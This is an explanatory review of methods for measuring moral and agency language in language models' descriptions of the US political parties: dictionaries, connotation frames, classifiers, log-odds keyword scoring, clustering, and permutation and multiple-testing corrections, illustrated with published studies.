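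In a label swap, equal counts therefore don't show that a model describes the parties in the same moral terms. A chatbot could use "fairness" ten times for each party, but in the sense of equal outcomes when describing Democrats and reward for effort when describing Republicans. Someone has to read the sentences around the most common moral words, or compare the words' embeddings as Kraft and Klemmensen did. Counts also can't show which party the model describes as more loyal, because "loyalty" can appear in praise of patriotism or in a complaint about loyalty to a leader.

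### When a model speaks as a partisan

The studies that most often come up in discussions of language models and moral foundations measure the moral language or opinions a model produces when someone tells it to be liberal or conservative, not how it describes Democrats and Republicans.

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons), an early example, used 3,000 short scenarios and asked models to explain why the behaviour in each was moral or immoral, once as a liberal and once as a conservative. That made 12,000 prompts for each of four models, all from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families and now long outdated. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons. In 49 of them, the difference went in the direction that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with more care and fairness words when the model answered as a liberal and more loyalty, authority and sanctity words when it answered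 as a conservative. The differences in the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point.

The moral words in those answers describe the behaviour in the scenario. If a model answering as a conservative calls stealing from a church "disgraceful", the word describes the theft and is not evidence of how the model would describe conservatives. The prompts also used the names of ideologies, not parties.

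*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire instead of a dictionary. The researchers gave four models statements such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns" and asked how strongly they agreed. The models answered first with no role, then as a liberal or a conservative, and finally as invented people described in detail, such as a 61-year-old hardware store owner in Iowa. The researchers compared the answers with an earlier survey of real liberals and conservatives, using d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

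When given no role, the models matched neither group. Their answers differed from real liberals' by 1.5 standard deviations on authority and 1.7 on purity, and from real conservatives' by 1.2 on fairness. They tended to agree with everything more than people did, which may be due more to a general tendency to agree with statements than to any political view. When told to answer as a liberal, they came within 0.34 standard deviations of real liberals on every foundation. When told to answer as a conservative, they differed from real conservatives by 0.49 to 0.84. The detailed conservative characters differed by 2.3 on purity and 2.6 on authority, because the models made them far more devoted to both than real conservatives are.

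That last result looks like a stereotype of conservatives, and it fits what Jeoung and colleagues found when they asked about Republicans directly. But the models' answers were numbers, so the study contains no descriptive vocabulary to count.

### Counting agency with verb lists, connotation frames and classifiers

The simplest way to measure agency is to have a program search each description for listed verbs such as "lead", "fight" and "push", as it would for moral words. The main problem is that this method doesn't record who did what to whom. "Democrats pressured activists" and "Activists pressured Democrats" get the same score, although only the first presents Democrats as the ones with power.

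Connotation frames deal with this by recording what a verb implies about its subject and object, including which of them holds power. "Overrule" gives power to the subject, while "beg" gives it to the object. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of how much chatbots sound like humans, cites 2017 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues on verbs that give their subject high or low power. To use the frames, a program must first parse the sentence and find the party's place in it. It will also miss agency that isn't expressed by a verb, as in "Republicans are the driving force in the House".

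A trained classifier instead learns from sentences that people have labeled as agentic or communal, then predicts the label of a new sentence from all its words. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built such a classifier for their Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE) benchmark. They define agentic language as proactive, such as speaking assertively, influencing others or starting tasks. Communal language is about caring for people, helping them and maintaining relationships.

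To get training data, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic version and a communal version. Two people checked the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases, which left 3,724 sentences. The classifier correctly labeled 91.7% of test sentences from this collection, compared with 46.7% for matching words from agentic and communal lists and 52.3% for a tool that scored text as positive or negative. Random guessing between two equally common labels would get about 50%.

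That is strong evidence against relying on word lists alone, but the classifier would probably score below 91.7% on political text. The test sentences came from biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten to be clearly agentic or communal, and biographies rarely mention blocking a nominee or whipping votes. The classifier also has only two labels, so it must label a sentence like "The party has 53 senators" agentic or communal even though it is neither.

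LABE scores each group by its ratio gap:

ratio gap = percentage of agentic sentences − percentage of communal sentences

A text with six agentic sentences and four communal ones has a ratio gap of 20 points. LABE averages the gaps for each group and uses the variance across groups as its bias score, so a score of 0 means every group has the same average gap. Variance is convenient for comparing many groups, but it doesn't show the direction of the difference. With only two parties, it is better to subtract one average gap from the other, because the sign of the result shows which party got the more agentic language.

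Wan and Chang tested versions of ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral with 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. The models generally showed larger gender differences than human writing did, with more agentic language for men. This finding rests on the biographies and reviews, because the researchers had no large human dataset of reference letters and instead used letters that a model had written from detailed biographies. In reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Black professors had the lowest agency scores, especially Black women. Differences were largest when the researchers combined race and gender. ChatGPT's average bias score was 43.5 for the combined groups, compared with 34.6 for gender and 25.1 for race.

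LABE also tested telling the models to avoid bias. The overall score fell from 56.8 to 34.0 for Llama 3, but rose from 45.8 to 57.1 for Mistral and barely changed for ChatGPT. LABE didn't test party labels, and its results give no reason to expect either party to get more agentic language, so it is useful to a party study for its method.

A newer approach is to have another language model judge the texts. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write persuasive messages to a male or female recipient, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-4o then compared each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 for 19 qualities, including how agentic and how communal the language was. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The final score averages the two results, with the sign of the second flipped,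 so if the message to a woman scores +2 for communal language when it comes first and the reversed comparison gives −1, the final score is 1.5. Across models, messages to women were more communal and messages to men more agentic.

This design is close to a label swap, and a judge can handle phrasing that no word list would include. But the judge is a language model and may have its own associations with the parties. Hiding the party names behind a placeholder, as BOLD did with ideologies, would reduce that risk, although the policies described may still reveal the party.

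### Agency, competence and approval

Pauli and colleagues count competence as part of agency, along with assertiveness and independence. This follows a long tradition in psychology of sorting impressions of people into two broad dimensions. One, usually called warmth or communion, combines friendliness with morality, and the other, called competence or agency, combines ability with assertiveness.

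A study of how models describe the parties needs separate scores for morality, friendliness, assertiveness and ability. A warmth score combines morality with friendliness, so a higher score for Democrats could mean that the model called them honest or just friendly. An agency score combines assertiveness with ability, so a higher score for Republicans could mean that the model called them forceful or just clever. "Skilled" suggests ability but no action, while "Democrats rushed through a botched bill" describes a party that acts but does it badly.

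A high agency score can reflect criticism as well as praise. "Obstructed", for example, is agentic and negative. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) encountered this problem when it placed stereotypes of 24 groups on scales of warmth and competence. Some groups' positions were unexpected, and the researchers suspected the cause was words like "dangerous" and "violent", which are insults but still suggest that someone can carry out their goals.

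Blame and morality are also separate. A writer can blame the party for an action ("Republicans obstructed the bill"), for its character ("Republicans are corrupt"), or for incompetence ("Republicans bungled the bill"), but only "corrupt" is plainly moral vocabulary.

### How often, and in which direction

Two more scores are easy to confuse. Representativeness is how much of a description is about a given quality, whether high or low. Direction is whether the words about that quality are high, such as "honest", or low, such as "dishonest". For a list of words about a party:

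moral representativeness = moral words ÷ all words

moral direction = (high moral words − low moral words) ÷ moral words

Suppose a model gives 50 words for each party. For the first party, 20 of the words are moral, 14 of them high and 6 low. For the second, 10 are moral, 7 high and 3 low. Moral direction is 0.4 for both parties, so comparing direction alone would show no difference. But moral representativeness is 0.4 for the first party and 0.2 for the second, because the model used moral words twice as often for the first.

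The distinction comes from research on people, in particular *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske). Americans rate both nurses and doctors as warm and competent on scales, but when they describe them freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and about competence for doctors.

In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) found the same separation in ChatGPT. They asked it for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social groups and scored the words with dictionaries. A group's direction score explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. Engineers and musicians had almost identical direction scores for competence, but a larger share of the words about engineers concerned competence. When they used surnames instead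 of group names, the figures rose to 37% and 27%, so the two scores aren't always so independent.

The direction of competence words clearly predicted how positively ChatGPT rated a group overall only when they made up a large share of the words about that group. A rare insult may matter less than a frequent one, and an average tone score can hide that difference.

### The closest studies of party labels

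No published study appears to report both morality and agency scores for a language model's descriptions of Democrats and Republicans. The closest is *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), which covers 87 groups, including Democrats and Republicans. It scores morality, friendliness, assertiveness and ability separately, using dictionaries with more than 15,700 terms. It includes a base model, Llama 3, as well as ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral.

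The study's tables, however, average across all 87 groups, which range from nurses to hackers, so they don't show how the parties compare. They do show why tone needs its own score. Llama 3's words about assertiveness mostly described groups as assertive (0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the tone of those words was slightly negative on average (−0.06).

The researchers have made their data public, so someone could calculate the party scores without a new experiment. But the prompt asked for single words that most Americans would think describe each group, so the lists reflect reputation and probably contain few verbs. *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, the later version by Nicolas and Caliskan, adds ChatGPT 4.5 and reports that the word lists also predict what models write when they tell stories about the groups. This makes it more plausible that the lists reveal something about longer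 text.

Other studies cover part of the question. Jeoung and colleagues measured the moral concerns that models attribute to each party, but not agency. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* used simulated partisans to rate how moral and hard-working each party's members are. But those ratings are the simulated partisans' opinions, and working hard is not the same as having power. *Of donkeys, elephants, and dehumanization* (2025) examines people's stereotypes of Republicans and Democrats, not those of language models.

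### Scoring two sentences

Two invented sentences show how much the choice of method can matter. They would work equally well with the parties reversed.

- Critics call Democrats "corrupt", but the party never blocked the ethics bill.
- The ethics bill was blocked by Republicans, who say that fairness requires more debate.

Assume that the moral dictionary contains "corrupt" (low), "fairness" (high) and "ethics" (neither high nor low), and that the agency list contains "block".

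| Method | Democratic sentence | Republican sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral word count | 2 | 2 |
| Moral direction | −0.5 (one low word out of two) | +0.5 (one high word out of two) |
| Agency verb list | 1 | 1 |
| Connotation frames, using word order only | The party has power | The bill has power |
| Connotation frames, with rules for negation and passive voice | Nobody blocked anything | Republicans have power |
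| Two-label classifier | Must choose agentic or communal | Probably agentic |
| Careful reader | Reports an accusation and denies an action | Reports an action and the party's stated reason |

The two sentences have identical simple counts, although one denies that a party blocked the bill and the other reports that a party did. "Ethics" counts as a moral word in both, but it appears only as part of the bill's name.

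In the Democratic sentence, "corrupt" is the critics' word. In the Republican one, "fairness" is the Republicans' own explanation, which the sentence neither accepts nor rejects. Scoring by moral direction does worse than the simple count because it treats the first sentence as an attack and the second as praise. A scorer should record who is speaking as well as whom the word describes, and put quoted or reported judgements in a separate column. These judgements are still worth keeping because a model that often repeats accusations against one party is treating the parties differently.

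Negation is easier to deal with. A program can look for "not", "never" or "failed to" near the verb, though it also needs to catch constructions like "refused to block". "Democrats are not honest" is still a moral judgement, so the program should count "honest" with its direction reversed instead of deleting every negated word.

In a passive sentence such as "The ethics bill was blocked by Republicans", the bill is the subject, so a program that assumes the subject is the actor will score the bill as having the power. Software that analyses grammar can usually find the actor after "by", but "The ethics bill was blocked" names no actor. If a model writes "Republicans blocked the bill" but "the bill was blocked" when Democrats did it, Republicans will get a higher agency score even if both parties blocked bills equally often. That difference in wording is real, and researchers should count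 passives without an actor separately.

Some of these errors cancel out in a comparison of the parties. If 5% of a model's moral words about each party are in quotation marks, ignoring the quotation marks will distort both counts about equally. The errors become serious when answers about one party contain more quoted criticism, denied accusations or sentences that leave out the actor. A researcher can check for this by hand-scoring a random sample of answers about each party and comparing the error rates.

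## Finding and clustering the words that differ

A dictionary method counts only the words on its list. If a model keeps calling one party "steadfast" and the other "obstructionist", and the dictionary contains neither word, the scores will not reflect that difference. A researcher can instead start from the model's answers and use a program to find keywords, which are words that appear more often in descriptions of one party than of the other according to a stated statistical test. The program then groups keywords with similar meanings into clusters, and the researcher checks whether any cluster concerns morality or agency.

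The procedure has eight steps:

1. Clean the text and set refusals aside.
2. Remove the prompt's own words, including the party's name.
3. Count how often each remaining word appears in the answers about each party.
4. Score each word by how much its use differs between the parties, allowing for chance.
5. Convert the highest-scoring words to embeddings.
6. Cluster the embeddings.
7. Name the clusters.
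8. Test the differences on answers that played no part in the earlier steps.

Researchers developed most of these steps on human writing, mainly politicians' speeches and texts about men and women. No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a language model's descriptions of Democrats and Republicans, so we can only infer its reliability for party labels from those other uses.

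### Cleaning the text

If the party names stay in the answers, "Republicans" will be the top keyword for Republicans. Replacing both names with the same placeholder prevents this. Other words identify a party almost as directly, such as "GOP", "liberal" and the names of politicians. In *Dialectograms* (2023), a comparison of the Reddit forums r/Republican and r/Democrats, several of the words the two forums used most differently were names like these. Such words show which party an answer is about but little about how it describes the party, so they belong in a separate list.

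The rest of the prompt matters less, because it is the same for both parties. But if a model restates the question more often for one party, words like "known" and "Congress" can become keywords.

Many programs also delete stop words, very common words such as "the", "not" and "her". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) argue against this in *Fightin' Words*. They compared speeches by Democratic and Republican senators, and "her" was plainly a political word in those on abortion. In descriptions of parties, "not" and "must" could be just as informative.

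Whether to merge "fight", "fights" and "fighting" depends on how much text there is. *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, 2026) kept word forms separate in a study of political Reddit, with about 30 million sentences from right-wing forums and 3 million from left-wing ones. A study with a few hundred short answers per party will probably need to merge them to get usable counts. The drawback is that merging counts "leading" in "leading Democrats" as a use of the verb "lead".

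### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious ways to compare two sets of texts can give misleading results. When Monroe and colleagues subtracted one party's word counts from the other's in Senate speeches about abortion, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more on the topic.

Dividing each count by the party's total number of words fixes that problem, but the difference between the two proportions still favours common words. By this measure, "to" was the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican. A word that makes up 5% of all speech will vary by more percentage points by chance than a word that makes up 0.01%.

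Ratios, by contrast, favor rare words, because a few extra uses, possibly all from one speech, are enough to produce a high ratio. In a Senate debate about abortion, the odds that a Republican would use a form of "baby" were 5.4 times the odds for a Democrat, which makes sense given the topic. But the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

A minimum count removes the rarest words, but those just above the cutoff then top the list. *Exploration of COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter* (2025), a study of American politicians' tweets, still used the raw ratio, calling a word distinctive if one party used it at least five times as often as the other. Some words in that study appeared only once and others more than 4,000 times. Under this rule, five uses against one would count as much as 4,000 against 800.

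### The log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior

The standard solution comes from the same 2008 paper. It compares the odds of a word in the two sets of texts, after adding some imaginary text to each, and then divides the result by its own uncertainty:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

variance ≈ 1 ÷ (y₁ + α) + 1 ÷ (y₂ + α)

z = δ ÷ √variance

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the answers about each party, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in those answers. The imaginary text is the prior. It has α₀ words, and α of them are the word in question. "Dirichlet" is the name of the probability distribution behind this calculation. The prior is informative if it contains each word in the same proportion as ordinary text, and uninformative if it contains the same small amount of every word.

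Suppose "fight" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about one party and 30 times in 10,000 words about the other. The prior adds 1,000 words to each side, including 10 uses of "fight". Then:

δ = ln(70 ÷ 10,930) − ln(40 ÷ 10,960) ≈ 0.56

variance ≈ 1/70 + 1/40 ≈ 0.039

z ≈ 0.56 ÷ √0.039 ≈ 2.8

A δ of 0.56 means that the odds of "fight" are about 1.75 times as high for the first party. The raw counts differ by a factor of 2, but the prior pulls the estimate toward no difference. If every word were an independent draw, a z of 2.8 or more in either direction would occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

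Two more invented words show how the scores disagree. The prior contains 60 uses of "the" and half a use of "filibuster".

| Word | First party | Second party | Difference in uses | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 620 | 560 | 60 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| fight | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| filibuster | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

"The" has the largest difference and "filibuster" the largest ratio, but "fight" has the strongest evidence behind it.

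In the Senate speeches, the z-scores showed that Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democrats talked about women and their right to choose. Some common words remained in the lists until Monroe and colleagues used an informative prior. This removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the 20 most Republican words and added words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal".

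Researchers choose the size of the prior, and their choice can determine the result. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) used every word of its background text as the prior. That is reasonable when the background is about as large as the texts, but a much larger background can hide real differences. If the prior in the "fight" example were 100 times as large, with 1,000 uses of "fight" in 100,000 words, z would fall from 2.8 to about 0.7. Researchers should therefore choose the size before looking at the keywords.

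A small difference can also produce a high z-score. With enough text, a word only 3% more common for one party can get a higher z-score than "fight" does here, so a list of keywords should include δ as well.

### A vocabulary comparison in news summaries

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) compared partisan vocabulary in text written by language models, though the models were not describing the parties. For *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, they collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now outdated, wrote a neutral, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article.

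The researchers ranked words by the difference in proportions between the two partisan sets, without accounting for chance. Many of the top words are familiar talking points, such as "reproductive" and "access" for Democrats on abortion, or "secure" and "fence" for Republicans on immigration. Others are puzzling, such as the top Republican words on guns, which were "find", "abide", "news", "issue" and "rare". The scores don't show whether these words came from many summaries or from one model's stock phrases.

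Vijay and colleagues also checked whether different models used the same partisan words. They report that the models' top-20 lists overlapped by an average of 55% for Democratic words and 52% for Republican words. But those averages include each model's 100% overlap with itself. Without these self-comparisons, the averages are 40.5% and 36.7%. The highest overlap was between LLaMA and Vicuna. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with extra training, so their agreement is weak evidence that unrelated models share a vocabulary.

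The study also trained classifiers to tell neutral summaries from partisan ones. On gun control, the classifiers were up to 9.5 percentage points less accurate with pro-Democratic summaries than with pro-Republican ones. This suggests that the neutral summaries were closer to the pro-Democratic ones, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't show which words made the difference.

### Turning keywords into clusters

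A list of 200 keywords is hard to interpret, and a pattern can be spread over many words that are individually too rare to score highly. "Battle", "confront" and "resist" might each appear only a few times, but their combined count might differ clearly between the parties. Clustering groups such words so that the researcher can add up their counts.

Each keyword first needs an embedding. A program can learn embeddings from the texts under study if they contain millions of sentences. A few thousand chatbot answers are far too few, so a party study would normally use embeddings already trained on a large collection of text. Most sets of pretrained embeddings have only one per word, which combines the word's different meanings. "Right" gets the same embedding whether the answer mentions a right to vote or the political right.

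The most common clustering method is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings, often at random. It assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make this sum small:

Σ (distance from each word to the centre of its cluster)²

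K-means puts every word into some cluster, even a word that resembles none of the others. The result can also depend on where the centres start, so it is sensible to run the program many times.

Density-based clustering requires the researcher to set a distance and a minimum number of neighbours, but not the number of clusters. If a word has enough others within that distance, they form a cluster, which keeps growing as long as its new members also have enough neighbours. Words too isolated to join a cluster are left out rather than forced into one, but with only 200 keywords, this may exclude most of the words. The choice of distance also affects the result, much as the choice of k does.

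BERTopic, a popular program for grouping texts by topic, normally uses a density-based method. *Modeling Political Discourse with Sentence-BERT and BERTopic* (2025) applied it to tweets by members of the two parties and found topics that split or merged over time. BERTopic clusters whole texts instead of keywords, so its groups are more likely to reflect subjects, such as taxes or border security, than moral or agency vocabulary.

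### The Reddit study

Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, used word clusters to study how online communities write about men and women. Their main example was r/TheRedPill, a dating forum with a reputation for misogyny. They had about 2.8 million comments from it, enough to train embeddings on the forum's own language.

They did not score words by counting them. Instead, they averaged the embeddings of words like "he" and "father" to get a male position, did the same for female words, and calculated:

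bias of a word = cosine similarity to the male position − cosine similarity to the female position

K-means then sorted the most biased adjectives for each gender into 45 clusters. A program called USAS, which assigns words to categories of meaning, labelled each cluster with its most common category. The researchers ranked the labels by how many clusters had them.

"Power, organizing" was the top label for men and ranked 61st for women. The top labels for women were about anatomy, sexual relationships and appearance. This is close to a finding about agency, and it didn't require writing a list of agency words.

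The difference is probably smaller than the gap in ranks suggests. There were more than 60 labels for each gender and only 45 clusters, so most labels can't have applied to more than a few clusters. "Power, organizing" also ranked third for men in r/dating_advice, a milder forum the researchers chose for comparison, so the label alone doesn't show what was unusual about r/TheRedPill.

Like raw ratios, scoring by embedding distance doesn't account for how much evidence there is for each word. "Tactician", one of the most male-biased adjectives, appeared only 29 times, while "casual", one of the most female-biased, appeared 6,773 times. *Frankly Speaking* (2026), a study of language about elections in Congress, reports a similar problem in comparing the parties. Democrats' use of "illegal" appeared to change meaning dramatically over 16 years, but Republicans used the word seven times as often,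 so the apparent change may just reflect how few Democratic examples there were.

Ferrer and colleagues checked whether their results were stable by repeating the analysis on ten random samples, each containing half the data. The differences in label ranks stayed similar, which is good evidence that a handful of comments didn't produce the pattern. But this check can't detect errors that affect every sample. For example, the program that picked out adjectives agreed with the researchers' own tagging only 71% of the time, and it treated the nouns "unicorn" and "bumble" (a dating app) as adjectives.

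### The study of court opinions

*Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) combined clustering with the log-odds method, so it is the closer model for a party study. It used 6.7 million documents of US case law. A program used pronouns and first names to sort sentences into those about men and those about women, and scored each word by its log-odds with the whole collection as the background. Baker Gillis kept the 250 words most associated with men and the 250 most associated with women.

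Baker Gillis separately sorted the vocabulary into 300 clusters with k-means, then deleted every word that was not among the 500. Seventeen clusters still had at least five words. One cluster of female words contained "incapable", "weak" and "feeble", and another contained "unchaste" and "seduced". The male clusters included "foreman", "employer" and "master", as well as "shot", "killed" and "fight". A researcher who started from a list of words about careers and families would have missed several of these words.

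The final test measured how close each cluster's words were to male and female terms in an embedding trained on the same case law. Sixteen of the 17 clusters showed significant bias, and 97% of the words were biased toward the same gender as the rest of their cluster.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the test is partly circular. The words were in the clusters only because judges used them more in sentences about one gender. Embeddings are also based on which words appear near each other, so most of those words were bound to be closer to that gender's terms. The threshold for significance was also only one standard deviation from the average word, which about a third of ordinary words would exceed in one direction or the other.

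Baker Gillis contrasts the clusters with a fixed list of eight employment words from earlier research. The full list leaned toward men by 0.03, but part of it leaned toward women by 0.013. Both numbers are small next to the standard deviation of 0.074, so the change of direction mostly shows that the list did not measure a clear difference. An employment list taken from the keywords leaned toward men by 0.19, but every word on it came from the 250 words most associated with men, so a large result was almost guaranteed.

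A party study could easily repeat this mistake. If a researcher finds the words that differ, groups them, and then tests the groups on the same answers, the test will nearly always show a difference.

### How clusters can mislead

Antonyms often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings lie close together. In the Reddit study, "lawful" and "unlawful" both fell under the label "Crime, law and order" in a pro-Trump forum. A study of Democrats and Republicans could put "honest" and "corrupt" in one cluster. Each cluster therefore needs separate counts for praise and blame, as a moral dictionary does.

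**The number of clusters** can change the finding. Suppose one party's keywords are "honest", "fair", "protect", "defend", "fight" and "push". With two clusters, "protect" and "defend" might join "honest" and "fair", and the party would seem to get mostly moral language. With a different number of clusters, they might join "fight" instead, and the party would seem to get mostly agency language. When Ferrer and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the results shared on average 7 of the 10 most common labels for each gender. That is fairly stable, but a finding that depends on one or two labels could still disappear.

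K-means groups words but doesn't name the groups, so someone has to decide that a group is about "morality". Automatic labels aren't neutral either. When USAS could not label a Reddit cluster that contained only the word "interracial", the program copied the label "Relationship: Intimate/sexual" from the nearest cluster, which contained "lesbian" and "bisexual".

Researchers also can't assume that the clusters of words will match a psychological theory. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) clustered the directions that represent six moral foundations inside a small language model, OLMo-2 1B. Supporters of Moral Foundations Theory put care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. None of the model's 16 layers showed that division, and care and sanctity shared a cluster in ten of them. The study examined one model's internal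 workings, but it is a good reason to define moral and agency vocabulary first and then have people name the clusters without knowing which party each belongs to.

**Repeated phrases.** Language models repeat themselves more than people do. Perez, Huang and colleagues trained one model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). In one version, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible usually drew an offensive reply. If a model describing a party ends 40 answers with "fighting for working families", the phrase adds 40 uses of an agency word to the count, and a program that clusters whole sentences may put those sentences in their own cluster.

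Counting the answers that contain a word, instead of every use of it, limits the effect of a single repetitive answer. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used this approach to measure how widely people use a word. Counting this way doesn't help when the model repeats a word in many answers to the same prompt.

### Testing on new answers, one prompt at a time

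Researchers can avoid circular tests by splitting the data before they start. With 50 prompts, they could use the answers to 25 to find the keywords, build and name the clusters, and decide which party should score higher on each. They would then use the answers to the other 25 only for the test. The split has to be by prompt because answers to the same prompt share stock phrases, which would pass the test if some of those answers were in each half.

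Using half the data makes the margins of error about 40% wider. But more answers are easy to collect from a model, so there is little reason to skip the split.

A simpler check doesn't require clustering. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculated each word's z-score separately on two datasets and ranked the words by the lower of their two scores, so only words that scored high in both ranked near the top. A study of how models describe the two parties could do the same with two sets of prompts or two models.

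The next problem is that the z-score treats every word as an independent piece of evidence. In the "fight" example, suppose each answer that used the word used it three times. The 60 uses would then come from 20 answers and the 30 from ten. Counting answers instead of uses would bring z below 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a standard word-level model that makes the same assumption classified debate speeches as pro-government or opposition. For the median speech, the model's estimated chance of being wrong was below one in 10⁸⁵.

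A permutation test avoids this by using the prompt as the unit. For each prompt, the researcher calculates the gap between the parties, such as moral words per 100 words about Democrats minus the same figure for Republicans. Swapping the party labels on all of a prompt's answers reverses the sign of its gap. If the label made no difference, the gap would be equally likely to have either sign. So the program tries every combination of swaps and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one.

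Suppose six prompts give gaps of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, an average of 0.6. There are 2⁶, or 64, combinations of signs, and four of them give an average of at least 0.6 or at most −0.6. The p-value is therefore 4/64, or about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold even though five of the six gaps are positive. With 25 prompts there are more than 33 million combinations, so the program tries a random sample of perhaps 10,000.

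Swapping all of a prompt's answers together is important because it tests whether the difference is consistent across prompts. Shuffling individual answers within each prompt tests only whether the label matters for those particular prompts, and one unusual prompt can be enough to give a significant result.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) used this kind of test in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* to compare methods over ten repetitions. One of their p-values was 0.002, the lowest that ten pairs can produce (2 out of 1,024).

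The last safeguard is to correct for the number of tests. If a study scores 2,000 words and the party label has no effect, about 100 words will pass the 1.96 cutoff by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 2,000 words, it raises the cutoff for z to about 4.2, so "fight" would no longer qualify. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the words that pass.

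The correction is less strict for clusters than for words because there are fewer clusters to test. With 20 clusters, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower under Bonferroni. A permutation test needs at least ten test prompts to produce a p-value that low.

### Dictionaries, clusters and automated proposals

Studies that use the same fixed dictionary can still compare their results, because the dictionary defines moral or agency vocabulary before anyone sees the answers. Clusters are different in every study, but they are better for finding words that a dictionary has missed. A researcher can then add those words to the dictionary and test the new version on fresh answers.

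Keywords can also show whether a dictionary suits the material. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* compared a sentiment dictionary with the words that separated government from opposition speeches. If the dictionary suited the debate, government speakers should have favoured its positive words and opposition speakers its negative ones. A study of the parties could likewise list the moral words that are also keywords. If the whole gap in moral vocabulary comes from "rights" and "care", it may only reflect policy names.

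Researchers can also take the word list from a source other than the chatbot's answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* adapted a 2010 method for measuring media slant, which compared the phrases newspapers used with phrases used in Congress, such as the Republicans' "death tax". Researchers can't tailor a list from Congress to fit a chatbot's answers. But such a list only measures whether the chatbot talks like Democrats or like Republicans, not how it describes them.

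Newer methods use a program to propose the differences in ordinary sentences. The most direct way is to show a language model some answers about each party and ask what differs. This can identify patterns that no single word captures, such as describing one party through its critics. But the model can only compare the examples that fit in the prompt, and its proposals may reflect its prior associations with the parties rather than the answers.

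*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole collection instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts each text's embedding into a long list of features, most of which are zero. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable idea. A statistical method then selects the features that best predict which group a text belongs to, and a language model reads texts with and without each selected feature and describes the difference.

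Movva and colleagues applied this to speeches by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. *Position* (2025), which recommends the technique for discovering unexpected patterns, lists some of the features. One was criticism of Congress for inaction or lack of progress. Such criticism accuses Congress of too little agency, but an agency dictionary could easily miss it, or even count it as high agency if the speaker said that Congress "failed to act". Other features were mentions of North Dakota and of people named Katie or Kathryn.

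A mixture of clear and unclear features is typical. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how a language model represents partisan tweets. Five of the ten most predictive features were recognisable political content, and the rest were harder to interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to turn features into statements about how two datasets differ, and the prompt includes a warning that some features are inaccurate.

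The same project has compared the outputs of different chatbots, which is very close to a label swap. The project's paper *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models did. The same method could compare one model's answers about the two parties.

Xu and colleagues tested these approaches on pairs of datasets built from summaries of congressional bills, with known differences planted between them. They scored each method's proposals from 0 (unrelated to the planted difference) to 1 (the same). In the easiest setting, asking GPT-4.1 directly scored about 0.33, barely above the 0.28 for descriptions of random groups of texts. The autoencoder method scored 0.56, and a version that also adjusted for topic scored 0.70.

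GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer models may do better when asked directly. The planted differences were also all differences of subject, such as mental health versus the drug industry. A method that recovers those may be worse at detecting different word choices on the same subject, such as describing one party as "principled" and the other as "tough".

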